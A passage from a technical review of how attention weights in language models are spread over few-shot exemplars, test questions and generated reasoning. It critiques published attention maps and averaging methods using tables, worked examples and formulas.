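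Each prompt had an instruction, three exemplars, an optional block of added text and the test question. The added text was either three relevant triples, unrelated triples (noise), or neutral sentences of the same length. The models were Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, and the questions came from three question-answering benchmarks. Zhang and Zhang recorded the weights in the last layer from the position of the first answer token. These are the shares on CommonsenseQA, for questions that the model got right without triples and wrong with relevant ones:

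| Model | Added text | Instruction | Exemplars | Triples | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 6.2% | 22.8% | – | 36.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Relevant triples | 5.4% | 13.3% | 10.3% | 40.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Noise triples | 5.3% | 14.0% | 7.7% | 41.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | 0.8% | 8.4% | – | 32.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Relevant triples | 0.7% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 33.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Noise triples | 0.6% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 34.3% |

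Across the benchmarks, triples took about 7% to 10% of the weight in Mistral, while neutral sentences took about 3%. Per token, a triple drew about 0.34% in Mistral and an exemplar 0.13%. The triples and neutral sentences were both closer to the answer than the exemplars were, so closeness alone doesn't explain the triples' higher weight.

The rows do not add up to 100%. Without triples, the regions account for 65% of the weight in Mistral and 42% in LLaMA. Zhang and Zhang do not report where the remaining weight went, though the start marker and other template tokens are likely candidates.

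The exemplars also lost more weight than simple competition can explain. If all other scores had stayed the same, triples with 10.3% of the weight would have reduced every other region's weight by 10.3%, taking the exemplars from 22.8% to 20.5% and lowering the question's weight too. Instead, the exemplars fell to 13.3% and the question's weight rose. The triples must have changed the other scores, presumably by altering the vectors at other positions in earlier layers.

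The claim that format matters and relevance does not is doubtful too. The table below gives the triples' share of the weight in four layers, for the same kind of questions:

| Layer | Mistral, relevant | Mistral, noise | LLaMA, relevant | LLaMA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 3.6% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| 31 (last) | 10.5% | 7.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

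In the first layer, where the keys reflect little beyond the tokens themselves, relevance barely affects attention weight. By layer 20, relevant triples get two to three times as much weight as noise.

Zhang and Zhang also rewrote the relevant triples as ordinary sentences. This lowered their share of attention by 17% to 29% in LLaMA. It had little effect in Mistral, where the share fell from 9.9% to 9.4% on CommonsenseQA and rose on one of the other benchmarks. So in Mistral, the triple format seems to attract weight when the facts are irrelevant, but relevant facts attract about as much weight in either format.

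The exemplars' share of attention weight fell from 22.8% to 13.3% when relevant triples turned a right answer from Mistral into a wrong one on CommonsenseQA, and from 23.5% to 13.4% when they turned a wrong answer into a right one. The drops were practically the same, so no one could have told from them whether the triples had helped.

However, there were few such questions. Among 200 CommonsenseQA questions, relevant triples fixed 14 of Mistral's answers and broke 18. The models also ran with their parameters rounded to 4 bits, which may have changed their behavior. In a check on 50 HotpotQA questions without triples, Mistral scored 32% at 16 bits and 22% at 4 bits. The study is also correlational, since Zhang and Zhang did not mask or alter any attention to see how the answers changed.

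### What the design of a model rules out

In many current models, most layers cannot attend freely to the exemplars. The most common restriction is a sliding window, which lets each position attend only to the last w tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a ratio of five of these local layers to one global layer, or four to one in the smallest model. *AnchorCredit* (2026) reports that the E4B version has 35 local layers with a window of 512 tokens and 7 global layers. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with 27 local layers, 5 global layers and a window of 128 tokens. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes one with three local layers to each global layer and a window of 2,048 tokens.

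Without its template, the earlier prompt has eight 150-token exemplars and a 60-token question. At the end of this prompt, a 2,048-token window covers everything, a 512-token window covers the question and the last three exemplars, and a 128-token window covers the question and less than half of the last exemplar. Once ZGCM-1 has written 128 tokens of its answer, its local layers can't attend to any of the prompt.

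Averaging attention over all layers is misleading in models that mix global and windowed layers. If the seven global layers of Gemma 4 E4B gave distant exemplars 30% of their weight, the average over all 42 layers would be only 5%, because the exemplars are outside the windows of the other 35. Windows also affect the sink. In small windowed models, Gu and colleagues found sinks on the first token of the text, but once that token was outside the window, they usually found none on the window's first token.

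Information from an exemplar outside the window can still reach a local layer indirectly, because a token inside the window may have picked it up in a lower layer. In theory, each layer extends the reach by another window. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the effective reach is much shorter.

**Sparse attention** skips tokens according to their content. According to LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, every layer of the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4 attends to the last 128 tokens in the ordinary way and to older text in compressed form. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, score the entries with a small separate component called an indexer, and attend to the 512 with the highest scores. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026)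 reports that the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 21 layers of the first kind and 20 of the second.

With eight exemplars, this selection keeps every entry, since 1,260 tokens make only 315 entries. With 100 exemplars there are about 3,765 entries, and a selecting layer reads 14% of them. The indexer drops the rest before the softmax, so their weight is exactly zero. In the layers that merge 128 tokens, an exemplar takes up about one entry, which may also contain the end of the previous exemplar, so these layers have no separate weight for a single number or word.

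The successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has 40 layers. The first two use only sliding-window attention, and the other 38 combine it with sparse attention. Some of these 38 layers reuse the selection made by a lower layer, so an attention weight of zero there does not reflect a new comparison. Most prompt tokens also skip much of the computation in the upper 20 layers, where the stored keys and values for distant text come directly from the output of layer 20. An attention map from those upper layers would lack most of the rows that show how prompt tokens attend to one another.

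**Hybrid models** replace most softmax layers with a form of linear attention. Qwen3.5 has three layers of a kind called Gated DeltaNet for every softmax layer, which in the 9-billion-parameter version makes 24 and 8 (*dQwen3.5*, 2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports the same ratio for a newer model and gives the formula. Each head keeps a matrix S of fixed size, which it updates at every token t:

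$$S_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_tv_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_t^{\top}q_t$$

Here α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, and I is the identity matrix. The factor α scales down everything stored so far. The term in brackets partly erases what the matrix holds under the current key, and the last term writes the new value vector in its place. The output y is what the matrix returns for the current query.

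By the time the model reaches the test question, these layers hold the exemplars only as part of S. *TokenGate* (2026) notes that such layers have no attention weights. Expanding the formula gives a coefficient for each earlier value vector, but these coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they can't be interpreted as each region's share of attention.

Losing direct access to all earlier text in most layers does not seem to make models worse. The Qwen team trained three otherwise similar models and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. The model with softmax attention to all earlier text in every layer scored 49.9%. The other two had such attention in only one layer out of four. The one that used a 128-token window in its other layers scored 51.2%, and the one that used Gated DeltaNet scored 53.8%. For Qwen3.5-9B, a complete set of attention maps covers only 8 of 32 layers,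 and the exemplars can also affect the answer through the other 24.

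## What can a map of one attention head show?

Cheng and colleagues found that corrupting the exemplars in a prompt usually had little effect on accuracy. To find out why, they mapped attention in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, as it solved a randomly chosen GSM8K problem after reading worked exemplars. The map shows head 0 of the last layer. A red line marks the end of the exemplars, and a green line marks the end of the whole input, after which the model's answer begins. In the rows for that answer, the exemplar columns are blue, meaning low weight. The columns between the two lines, which hold the test question and the instruction, are warmer. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the model "largely ignores exemplars during inference" and relies more on the prompt template.

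### One head out of 784

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers for this model, each with 28 query heads, so the map shows one of 784 heads. Cheng and colleagues count layers from 0, so they call the last one the 27th. Each group of seven query heads shares one set of keys and values, but every head has its own queries and so its own attention weights. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) notes that the software returns a separate map for each query head in models of this type.

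Cheng and colleagues' appendix also has maps of all 28 heads in the last layer, and one map per layer that averages its 28 heads. They say they chose head 0 because heads 10 to 13 showed nothing meaningful and the others varied little. They also describe attention to the exemplars as low in the averaged maps and on problems from MATH.

Head 0 may well look typical of its layer, but the last layer is an odd place to look for a model's use of its exemplars. The 756 heads in the lower layers run before head 0 and may already have brought information from the exemplars to the position where the model is writing. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model that also has 28 layers, and found that the heads best at picking out the right option in multiple-choice questions were in layers 16 to 22. The very late layers had no strong ones. Although the task and model are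 different, this result makes the last layer a poor stand-in for the rest.

### From weight to color

Raw attention weights differ so much in size that a plain picture of them shows little. Cheng and colleagues therefore convert each weight a into a color value c:

$$c = 1+\frac{\operatorname{clip}\big(\ln(a+10^{-7}),\,-15,\,0\big)}{15}$$

They add 10⁻⁷ to each weight because zero has no logarithm, then take the natural logarithm and raise anything below −15 to −15. They then divide by 15 and add 1 to get a color value between 0 (blue) and 1 (red). A weight of 1 is fully red, and any weight below about 0.0000002 is fully blue. In between, a tenfold drop in weight lowers the color value by about 0.15, so a weight of only 0.00055 falls at the middle of the scale.

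Here is an invented row for a prompt with 1,000 exemplar tokens and 100 question tokens:

| Region | Weight per token | Color | Region share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.2 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Other exemplar tokens (1,000) | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 50% |
| Test question (100) | 0.003 | 0.61 | 30% |

The exemplars get the most weight but have the coldest color. The caption adds to the confusion by describing the colors as attention scores from 0 to 1. A reader who took this literally would read a color value of 0.49 as a weight of about one half, which is almost a thousand times too high.

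The logarithm does not itself make the exemplars look neglected. On a plain scale from 0 to 1, weights of 0.0005 and 0.003 would both be practically pure blue, and only the first token would stand out. The trouble is that color shows weight per token, while the conclusion is about the exemplars as a whole. What a blue region adds up to depends heavily on the shade:

| Color | Weight per token | Share of 1,000 such tokens |
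|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000013 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.000006 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.000027 | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.00012 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.00055 | 55% |

None of these colors is above the middle of the scale. If the exemplar region in Cheng and colleagues' map is mostly around 0.2, head 0 gives the exemplars almost no weight, but if it is around 0.45, they could be getting a quarter of the weight. Cheng and colleagues describe the regions only by color and don't add up the weights, so readers can't tell from the picture which is true. A region that is nearly all deep blue could also contain one exemplar token with a weight of 0.3, which would be easy to miss because it would be a single column among more than a thousand.

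### A contrast that the mask creates

Cheng and colleagues contrast the blue region at the lower left, where the answer attends to the exemplars, with the warmer upper left, where the exemplars attend to one another. Some of this contrast would appear in any head. Because of the causal mask, all of an exemplar token's weight falls in the upper left. Early rows also have fewer tokens to share the weight. Even a head that spread its weight evenly would produce a map that got colder toward the bottom. It would give each token 1% of the weight in row 100, for a color value of 0.69, and 0.08% in row 1,200, for a color value of 0.53.

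In the last layer, the upper left of the map doesn't affect the answer either. No later layer uses head 0's output at the exemplar positions, and the model's next-token predictions there go unused because the prompt already contains the next token. Only the rows from the end of the prompt onward affect the answer.

### What a map does show

For those rows, a map with numbers attached gives direct, exact information about one step of the computation. If head 0 gives all the exemplar tokens together 0.6% of its weight while the model writes "12", the head adds almost nothing from exemplar positions to the residual stream at that moment, unless the value vectors at those positions are unusually long.

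Maps also make it easy to recognize heads that do the same thing at every position in the text. A head that attends to the previous token makes a bright stripe just below the main diagonal. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows a clear example, head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2. An attention sink on the first token appears as a bright first column.

Stripes can lie much further from the diagonal. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) lists stripes at distances including 683 and 1,487 tokens for the first head of the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the end of a prompt with eight 150-token exemplars and a 60-token question, 683 tokens back is in the fourth exemplar. With only two such exemplars, the whole prompt would be shorter than 683 tokens. A head can therefore put weight on an exemplar because it is at a certain distance, whatever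 the exemplar contains.

Maps are most informative when used to compare two prompts that differ in one respect. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this for a head in the company's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head put a weight of 0.87 on an unrelated word "a" when it reached "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The weight fell to 0.08 when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Since the rest of the text stayed the same, the country's name must have caused the change in weight.

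Cheng and colleagues' own comparison is less controlled. They found slightly more attention to the exemplar region when the prompt had a single exemplar written by DeepSeek-R1, but no matching improvement in accuracy. That exemplar differs from the traditional ones in length, style and quality, and length alone changes the color on the map. If the exemplars get 10% of the weight, the color is 0.39 when they have 1,000 tokens and 0.43 when they have 500.

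### What the map leaves out

An ordinary map leaves out the value vectors. To include them, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. In the four-token example from the beginning, "7" and "Answer:" have the same weight, 0.20, so they would have the same color on an ordinary map. The value vector of "7" is twice as long, so its value-weighted attention is 0.39, compared with 0.20 for "Answer:". An attention sink with a value vector of (0, 0) would disappear from the value-weighted map, however bright it was on the ordinary one.

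The map also labels columns by token, although the vector at a position can contain information from other positions. The weight on "a" in the Zambia text is an example. Luger and colleagues traced it to a head in an earlier layer, which attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote information about Zambia at the position of "a", where the later head responded to it. They remark that no one could have seen this from the tokens alone.

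The same could happen in Cheng and colleagues' prompts, where each exemplar includes the instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. With eight exemplars, the prompt has nine copies of this instruction, and only the ninth lies between the red and green lines. The tokens of that last copy can attend to the other eight and to the worked answers that follow them. So when a head puts strong weight on the "prompt template", those positions may already carry information from the exemplars.

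One prompt also shows little about what a head does in general. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. Across a broad sample of text, it also attended from the end of a long word to its beginning ("ability" to "interpret") and from the last three digits of a year to the first ("776" to "1"). Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) likewise criticizes the habit of giving heads fixed names based on scores that depend on the input.

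GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems. Head 0's map might look much the same on all of them, but one randomly chosen problem can't show that, and the appendix does not report how the map varies between problems.

### What averaging hides

An obvious remedy for looking at one head is to average over many, as Cheng and colleagues did for each layer. Suppose that a layer has two heads:

| | Exemplars | Test question | Template |
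|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Head B | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Two heads that each gave the exemplars 40% and the question 50% would have the same average. Removing either of them would leave half of what this layer reads directly from the exemplars, whereas removing head A in the first case would cut off all of it.

Averaging attention across a layer's heads can hide what one head does, especially when the layer has many heads. If one head in a layer of 28 gives the exemplars 80% of its attention and each of the others gives them 1%, the average is 3.8%. This matters because a model's behavior can depend on a few heads. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measured how much each head's output favored a counterfactual answer over the factual one, and found that a few specialized heads contributed the most.

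A low average still limits how much weight any one head can give the exemplars. With 28 heads, no head can have more than 28 times the average, so if the average exemplar share were 0.1%, no head in the layer could give the exemplars more than 2.8% of its weight. Cheng and colleagues' averaged maps could therefore be stronger evidence than their map of head 0 if they came with numbers. A color of 0.2 across 1,000 exemplar tokens would limit every head in the layer to 17%, while a color of 0.4 would allow some heads to put all of their weight on the exemplars.

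The order of averaging and color scaling also matters. Suppose an exemplar token gets a weight of 0.28 from one head and zero from the other 27. Averaging the weights first gives 0.01, which scales to a fairly warm color value of 0.69. Averaging the color values instead gives 0.03, which is almost pure blue. Cheng and colleagues don't state the order, but their scaling procedure takes a single matrix as input, which suggests that they averaged first. If so, a token with strong weight in one head should still be visible.

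### How researchers obtain the weights

The software that normally runs language models does not keep attention weights. A 1,260-token prompt with eight exemplars produces about 1.2 billion weights across the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B, or 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. With 100 exemplars, the weights would take up over 350 gigabytes.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to compute a head's output without ever storing the full matrix in the graphics processor's main memory. The method processes the tokens in blocks and computes each block's output as if the block were the whole text. It then combines these outputs, weighting each by its block's sum of exponentiated scores, as in the earlier split between exemplars and question.

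We can check it on the four-token example by making "7" and "eggs" one block and "step" and "Answer:" another. The first block has a sum of 10.11 and an output of (0.54, 1.46). The second has a sum of 3.72 and an output of (1.00, 0.27). Then

$$\frac{10.11\times(0.54,\ 1.46)+3.72\times(1.00,\ 0.27)}{13.83}=(0.66,\ 1.14)$$

which is the output from before. Within its block, "eggs" had a provisional weight of 0.73. Its true weight, 0.53, depends on the total over both blocks, and the method never needs to write it down. (The actual program also subtracts the largest score before exponentiating, to avoid enormous numbers.)

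On GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues cut main-memory reads and writes from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) stresses that the result is exact. The model therefore behaves the same, and only the record of the attention weights is missing.

A researcher has to switch to slower code to get that record. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for the widely used transformers library, explains that the basic version of attention builds the full matrix and the optimized versions avoid building it. If a user asks for the weights while running PyTorch's fast version, the library gives a warning and switches to the basic one, according to Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*.

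On one model's page, a user reported that the model's code could not return attention weights (roeehendel, in *Extracting attention maps*). The same code ignored requests to mask tokens without any warning, which could ruin an experiment that relied on masking. Cheng and colleagues took their attention weights from the transformers library but ran their accuracy tests with vLLM, a faster program. The maps and the accuracy figures therefore come from separate runs, though this should make little difference.

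Attention weights are easy to draw once they are available. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) introduced BertViz, a tool with three views, which draw lines between tokens for chosen heads, show all layers and heads together, and show the query and key vectors behind a weight. Its documentation suggests displaying only some layers when the model or the input is large (BertViz), so few-shot prompts with long examples are awkward to view whole. The guide *Mechanistic Interpretability* lists CircuitsVis, a similar interactive tool for attention patterns, beside TransformerLens, a library that loads an open model and lets users record or change its internal activations.

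All of these tools require access to the model's internals. Alibaba's Qwen team released the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B, so anyone can redraw Cheng and colleagues' maps, but it offered Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus only as hosted services. A customer sends text and gets text back, while the query and key vectors stay on the company's servers. The customer can't work out the attention weights from the text alone, because very different heads could produce the same answer.

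The public can examine a closed model's heads only through what its developer releases. When Anthropic released the code of HeadVis, it also published a demo with some of Claude Haiku 3.5's heads and another with all the heads of Google's open model Gemma 3 1B. The Haiku demo uses precomputed results, so outsiders can't give it a few-shot prompt of their own. The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers can't test whether the pattern in Qwen2.5-7B still holds in them.

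### What to ask of a published map

A reader should first check whether the paper reports each region's share of the attention, its number of tokens and how the first token was treated. The shares are easy to report, because drawing the map already requires the weights and adding them up takes a few lines of code. If a paper gives only the map, the colors may show logarithms of the weights, and a statement that a region gets "little attention" may describe single tokens rather than the region's total.

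It also matters how researchers chose the heads, rows and prompts. A head they chose before looking at any maps is better evidence than one they chose because its map was clear. Measuring many prompts is feasible, at least with small models. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* used 500 texts to study first-token sinks in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Averages over all layers mislead when many of them use sliding windows, so it also helps to check which layers can attend to all earlier tokens. In OLMo3, three of every four layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens (*ArchSpace*, 2026).

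Finally, Cheng and colleagues do not show the same head's map for a task where the model certainly uses the exemplars. For example, the exemplars could label fruits "foo" and tools "bar", and the test question could ask about a hammer. A model that reliably answers "bar" must have got the label from the exemplars. If the exemplar region were just as blue in that map, the blue in the GSM8K map would not be evidence that the model ignores its exemplars. If the region were much warmer, their reading would gain real support. They did find older models that solved more problems with exemplars than without, but all of their maps are of Qwen2.5-7B solving mathematics problems.

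## How does the weight shift while the model writes its answer?

As the answer grows, it takes some of the attention weight that would otherwise go to the exemplars and the question. In models that reason at length, it soon has more tokens than both.

### The answer takes weight from the prompt

Write S_G for the summed exponentiated scores of the generated tokens. Leaving the template aside, the exemplars' share is then

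$$\frac{S_E}{S_E+S_Q+S_G}$$

and the question's share has the same denominator. Take the earlier head that scores question tokens 20 times as high as exemplar tokens, with eight 150-token exemplars and a 60-token question. If it scores generated tokens like exemplar tokens, the weight shifts as follows:

| Tokens written | Exemplars | Test question | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
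| 100 | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 81% |

The split λ between exemplars and question stays the same, as it does with a sink. In a real model it can change, because each new token brings a new query. A head might put more weight on "6 eggs" in the question while the model writes "2 × 6", and more on the exemplars' last lines when the model is about to write "The answer is".

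A fall in the prompt's share of attention therefore has to be compared with a baseline. A head that weighted every token equally would give this prompt 11% of its weight after 10,000 generated tokens. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that attention to the input fell as reasoning got longer, and links the decline to models neglecting their safety instructions. But some decline is inevitable, and only a steeper one than the token counts imply would suggest that the model is increasingly disregarding its prompt.

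Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, account for length by comparing the prompt's share of the weight with what uniform attention would give. They followed this share step by step in five reasoning models, averaging over all layers without separating the sink. A classifier then used the trend to tell normal reasoning from endless reconsidering and from loops, with an average score (micro-F1) of 89.8%. That score is only weak evidence about the prompt share alone, because the classifier also received the length of the output, which by itself should separate many loops from short answers, and a measure of how similarly the model attended to the same words in the prompt and in its own text. The printed formula for the prompt share also sums over the generated positions, contrary to the description in the text, so it is unclear which share they measured.

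The sink can distort such figures too. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that deeper layers put an average of up to 32.9% of their weight on the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start) and describes this as sink behavior.

### What the final answer attends to in reasoning models

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the sink its own category. They studied three small models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, using 100 problems per model from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. To get region shares, they summed the weights from the final answer's tokens to each region and averaged the sums over all heads and layers. The prompts had no exemplars.

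As the model writes its answer, it puts the most weight on the parts of the answer it has already written, then a substantial amount on the reasoning, and relatively little on the question and instructions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the question gets little weight because it is short and far from the answer. It could still get more weight per token than the reasoning.

Part of the reasoning's share also comes from its length. Some heads in the first layers gave it a lot of weight only because they spread their attention almost evenly over everything. Heads in the middle layers (8 to 16 in the Llama-based model) instead moved their weight along the reasoning from beginning to end as the answer progressed, often stopping near a word such as "wait", where the model had begun to check its work.

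Averages over heads can hide what individual heads do, as one failure shows. A model had to simplify an expression whose constant term was −24, but wrote in its reasoning that the constant was 0. Averaged over all heads, the weight at that point fell mostly on nearby words. But one middle-layer head put about five times as much weight as the average on an earlier statement that the r³ term was zero. The same head also attended to the correct −24.

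To check that the reasoning affects the answer, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They recorded the model's internal activations on one question and inserted them into a run on the other, at the reasoning token that stated the result. In their main example, this moved the model's preference up to about halfway from one answer to the other. The effect of changing the reasoning token's activations faded in the middle layers, where changes at the answer's position began to matter. This is consistent with information moving from the reasoning to the answer in those layers, although the experiment did not test individual attention heads.

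In a toy model, the prompt's share of the weight can become very small. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes two-layer models trained to solve graph problems. The prompt lists the graph's edges, and the model then produces a series of "thoughts", which are vectors that it feeds back to itself instead of words. When the model predicted the answer, the first layer's heads put about half of their weight on the latest thought and 2.3% on all the edges combined. The answer depends on the edges, so the thoughts probably already contained most of the edge information the model needed.

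### How long the prompt leaves a trace

Weight can fall without the prompt's influence falling equally fast. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the influence by running a model on two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, written by people. Any difference between the model's internal vectors at the same point in that text must come from the prompts. After t tokens, the difference shrank roughly as

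$$t^{-\alpha}$$

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models, beyond the first layers. Text ten times as long thus left a trace 3.5 to 5 times as weak, while a fixed prompt's share of uniform attention eventually falls tenfold. Part of the trace can survive because later tokens pick up information about the prompt and pass it on, which Xiang calls relay. Training weakens relay, and untrained networks kept the trace for longer.

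Xiang also raised the scores of the prompt's tokens just enough to cancel the dilution. In models at an early stage of training, the trace then stopped fading, which is causal evidence that the lost weight matters. But the prompts in these tests were ordinary sentences followed by unrelated text, whereas the wording of a few-shot answer may come from the exemplars. Once the model has written "2 trays hold 2 × 6 = 12 eggs", later tokens can pick up the exemplars' style from that sentence.

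Early tokens of the answer can also continue to affect later text directly. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the first token of a reasoning model's output and kept the rest of the opening unchanged. The remaining reasoning became longer or shorter depending on the first token. Stopping later positions from attending to that token removed much of the difference in length.

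### Step by step through a few-shot answer

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) followed individual reasoning steps in a prompt with exemplars. They gave Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023, six worked exemplars about invented creatures and then a question of the same kind. In one question, a jompus is wooden, an impus is a jompus and Stella is an impus, and the model had to say whether Stella is wooden. They divided the written reasoning into ten steps and looked for the attention heads whose output directly favored the correct next word. They found these heads only in layer 16 or later, out of 32, and worked backwards from them to the tokens the word came from.

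The model drew on different parts of the text as its answer grew. When it first wrote that Stella is an "impus", eight attention heads took the word from the question. When it later concluded that Stella is a "jompus", four heads took the word from the question and four from the model's earlier reasoning. Other heads, mostly before layer 16, took the same word from the exemplars, where it had a different role and did not indicate the answer. There were fewer of these routes from the exemplars in later steps.

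Dutta and colleagues also plotted the attention weight on each token, averaged over all heads. Their plots cover the exemplars and the question but not the start markers, where the sink usually forms. When the model was about to write its first word, the character's name, the weight had small peaks on the first word of the response in most of the exemplars. They found similar patterns at each of the other steps, so the weight moves through the exemplars in parallel with the answer. The peaks were higher in later exemplars. These patterns would not be visible in a region's share of the weight, since a few peaks hardly change the total for several hundred tokens.

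However, the intact model may use different routes. To make the search manageable, Dutta and colleagues first disabled between 475 and 663 of the 1,024 heads, depending on the step, which preserved about 90% of the correct predictions. The task was also hard for Llama-2 7B, which got every step right on only 35.9% of the problems.

### Exemplars that the model writes itself

A model can also write its own exemplars, which then belong to the generated text. *Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using them. In the integrated prompt, the model makes up a problem similar to the test question, answers it, and then answers the test question in the same response. In the decoupled prompt, the model makes up the problem in a separate exchange, and a new prompt includes it as an ordinary exemplar. For a question about putting 5 balls into 3 boxes,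 the model made up one about 4 balls and 2 boxes. Both prompts allowed only final answers, without any working.

The integrated prompt gave the highest accuracy with every model:

| Model | GSM8K: no exemplar | GSM8K: decoupled | GSM8K: integrated | MATH: no exemplar | MATH: decoupled | MATH: integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 49.1% | 57.9% | 33.3% | 37.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 50.5% | 54.6% | 33.3% | 32.6% | 37.9% |
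| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.0% | 36.5% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.7% | 33.6% | 35.2% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1% | 11.6% | 16.5% | 7.0% | 9.9% | 12.9% |

To explain the difference, Gwak and colleagues measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from every token of the final answer to the exemplar and to the test question. They averaged over all heads and layers, but do not state whether a region's figure is the sum of its weights or the mean per token, and they do not mention the sink. When the model had just written the exemplar, the exemplar got more weight and the question got less than when the prompt supplied the exemplar. A paired t-test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for both differences, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were large. The extra weight on the exemplar was in layers 0 to 12 and 23 to 31, with little difference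 in the layers between.

Gwak and colleagues conclude that creating the exemplar helps the model to use it. But their two prompts also put the text in a different order:

| Prompt | Order |
|---|---|
| Integrated | test question, exemplar, answer |
| Decoupled | exemplar, test question, answer |

In both cases, the region closer to the answer gained weight. A preference for recent text would produce the same result, whoever wrote the exemplar. The causal mask also lets the exemplar's tokens attend to the test question only in the integrated prompt, so some of the weight on the exemplar there may carry information about the question.

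An experiment by Gwak and colleagues helps separate the effect of an exemplar's position from the effect of creating it. They supplied the exemplar in the prompt and had the model copy it out before answering. On MATH, copying raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.65% to 35.93%, compared with 37.86% for the integrated prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 36.35% to 37.78%, compared with 38.40% for the integrated prompt. Copying therefore closed 63% of the gap between the baseline and the integrated prompt for GPT-4o and 70% for Gemini, although the model didn't create the exemplar. They still call the generation process the main factor, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

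Llama-3.3-70B scored 33.8% on GSM8K when it wrote 50 random characters instead of a problem, hardly more than the 33.6% it scored with a supplied exemplar, so extra text alone does little. GPT-4o scored 33.68% on MATH when given the exemplars it had written under the integrated prompt, so better exemplars account for about a fifth of the gap there. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a relevant exemplar after the question, where its tokens can attend to the question, much as in the repeated prompts that Leviathan and colleagues tested. Gwak and colleagues ran the copying test only on closed models, so no one knows whether a copied exemplar also receives the extra attention weight, which the same test on Llama would show.

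### Long passages inside exemplars

Different parts of an exemplar can get very different weights. In reading-comprehension tasks, each exemplar contains a passage, a question about it and an answer. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Passage*, replaced the passages with random tokens and left the questions and answers as they were. These are the F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, for four exemplars from TriviaQA:

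| Exemplars | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 74.4 |
| Full passages | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Random tokens, a quarter as long | 74.5 | 89.0 |
| Passages removed | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| Full passages, random questions | 63.5 | 80.7 |
| Full passages, random answers | 64.2 | 7.3 |

Both models did better with meaningless passages in the exemplars than with real ones. Llama-2-13B still needed something in place of the passage, probably because the exemplars otherwise didn't look like the test item, which has a passage.

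The attention measurements seem to agree. In five layers, Sun and colleagues measured the average attention from the position that generates the first answer token to each part of the prompt. In the first layer, all parts of the exemplars received about the same weight. In the other four, the passages received less than the questions and answers. The instructions received the most weight apart from the test item. Some of that weight may come from the attention sink, since the prompt begins with an instruction and Sun and colleagues do not say how they treated the first token.

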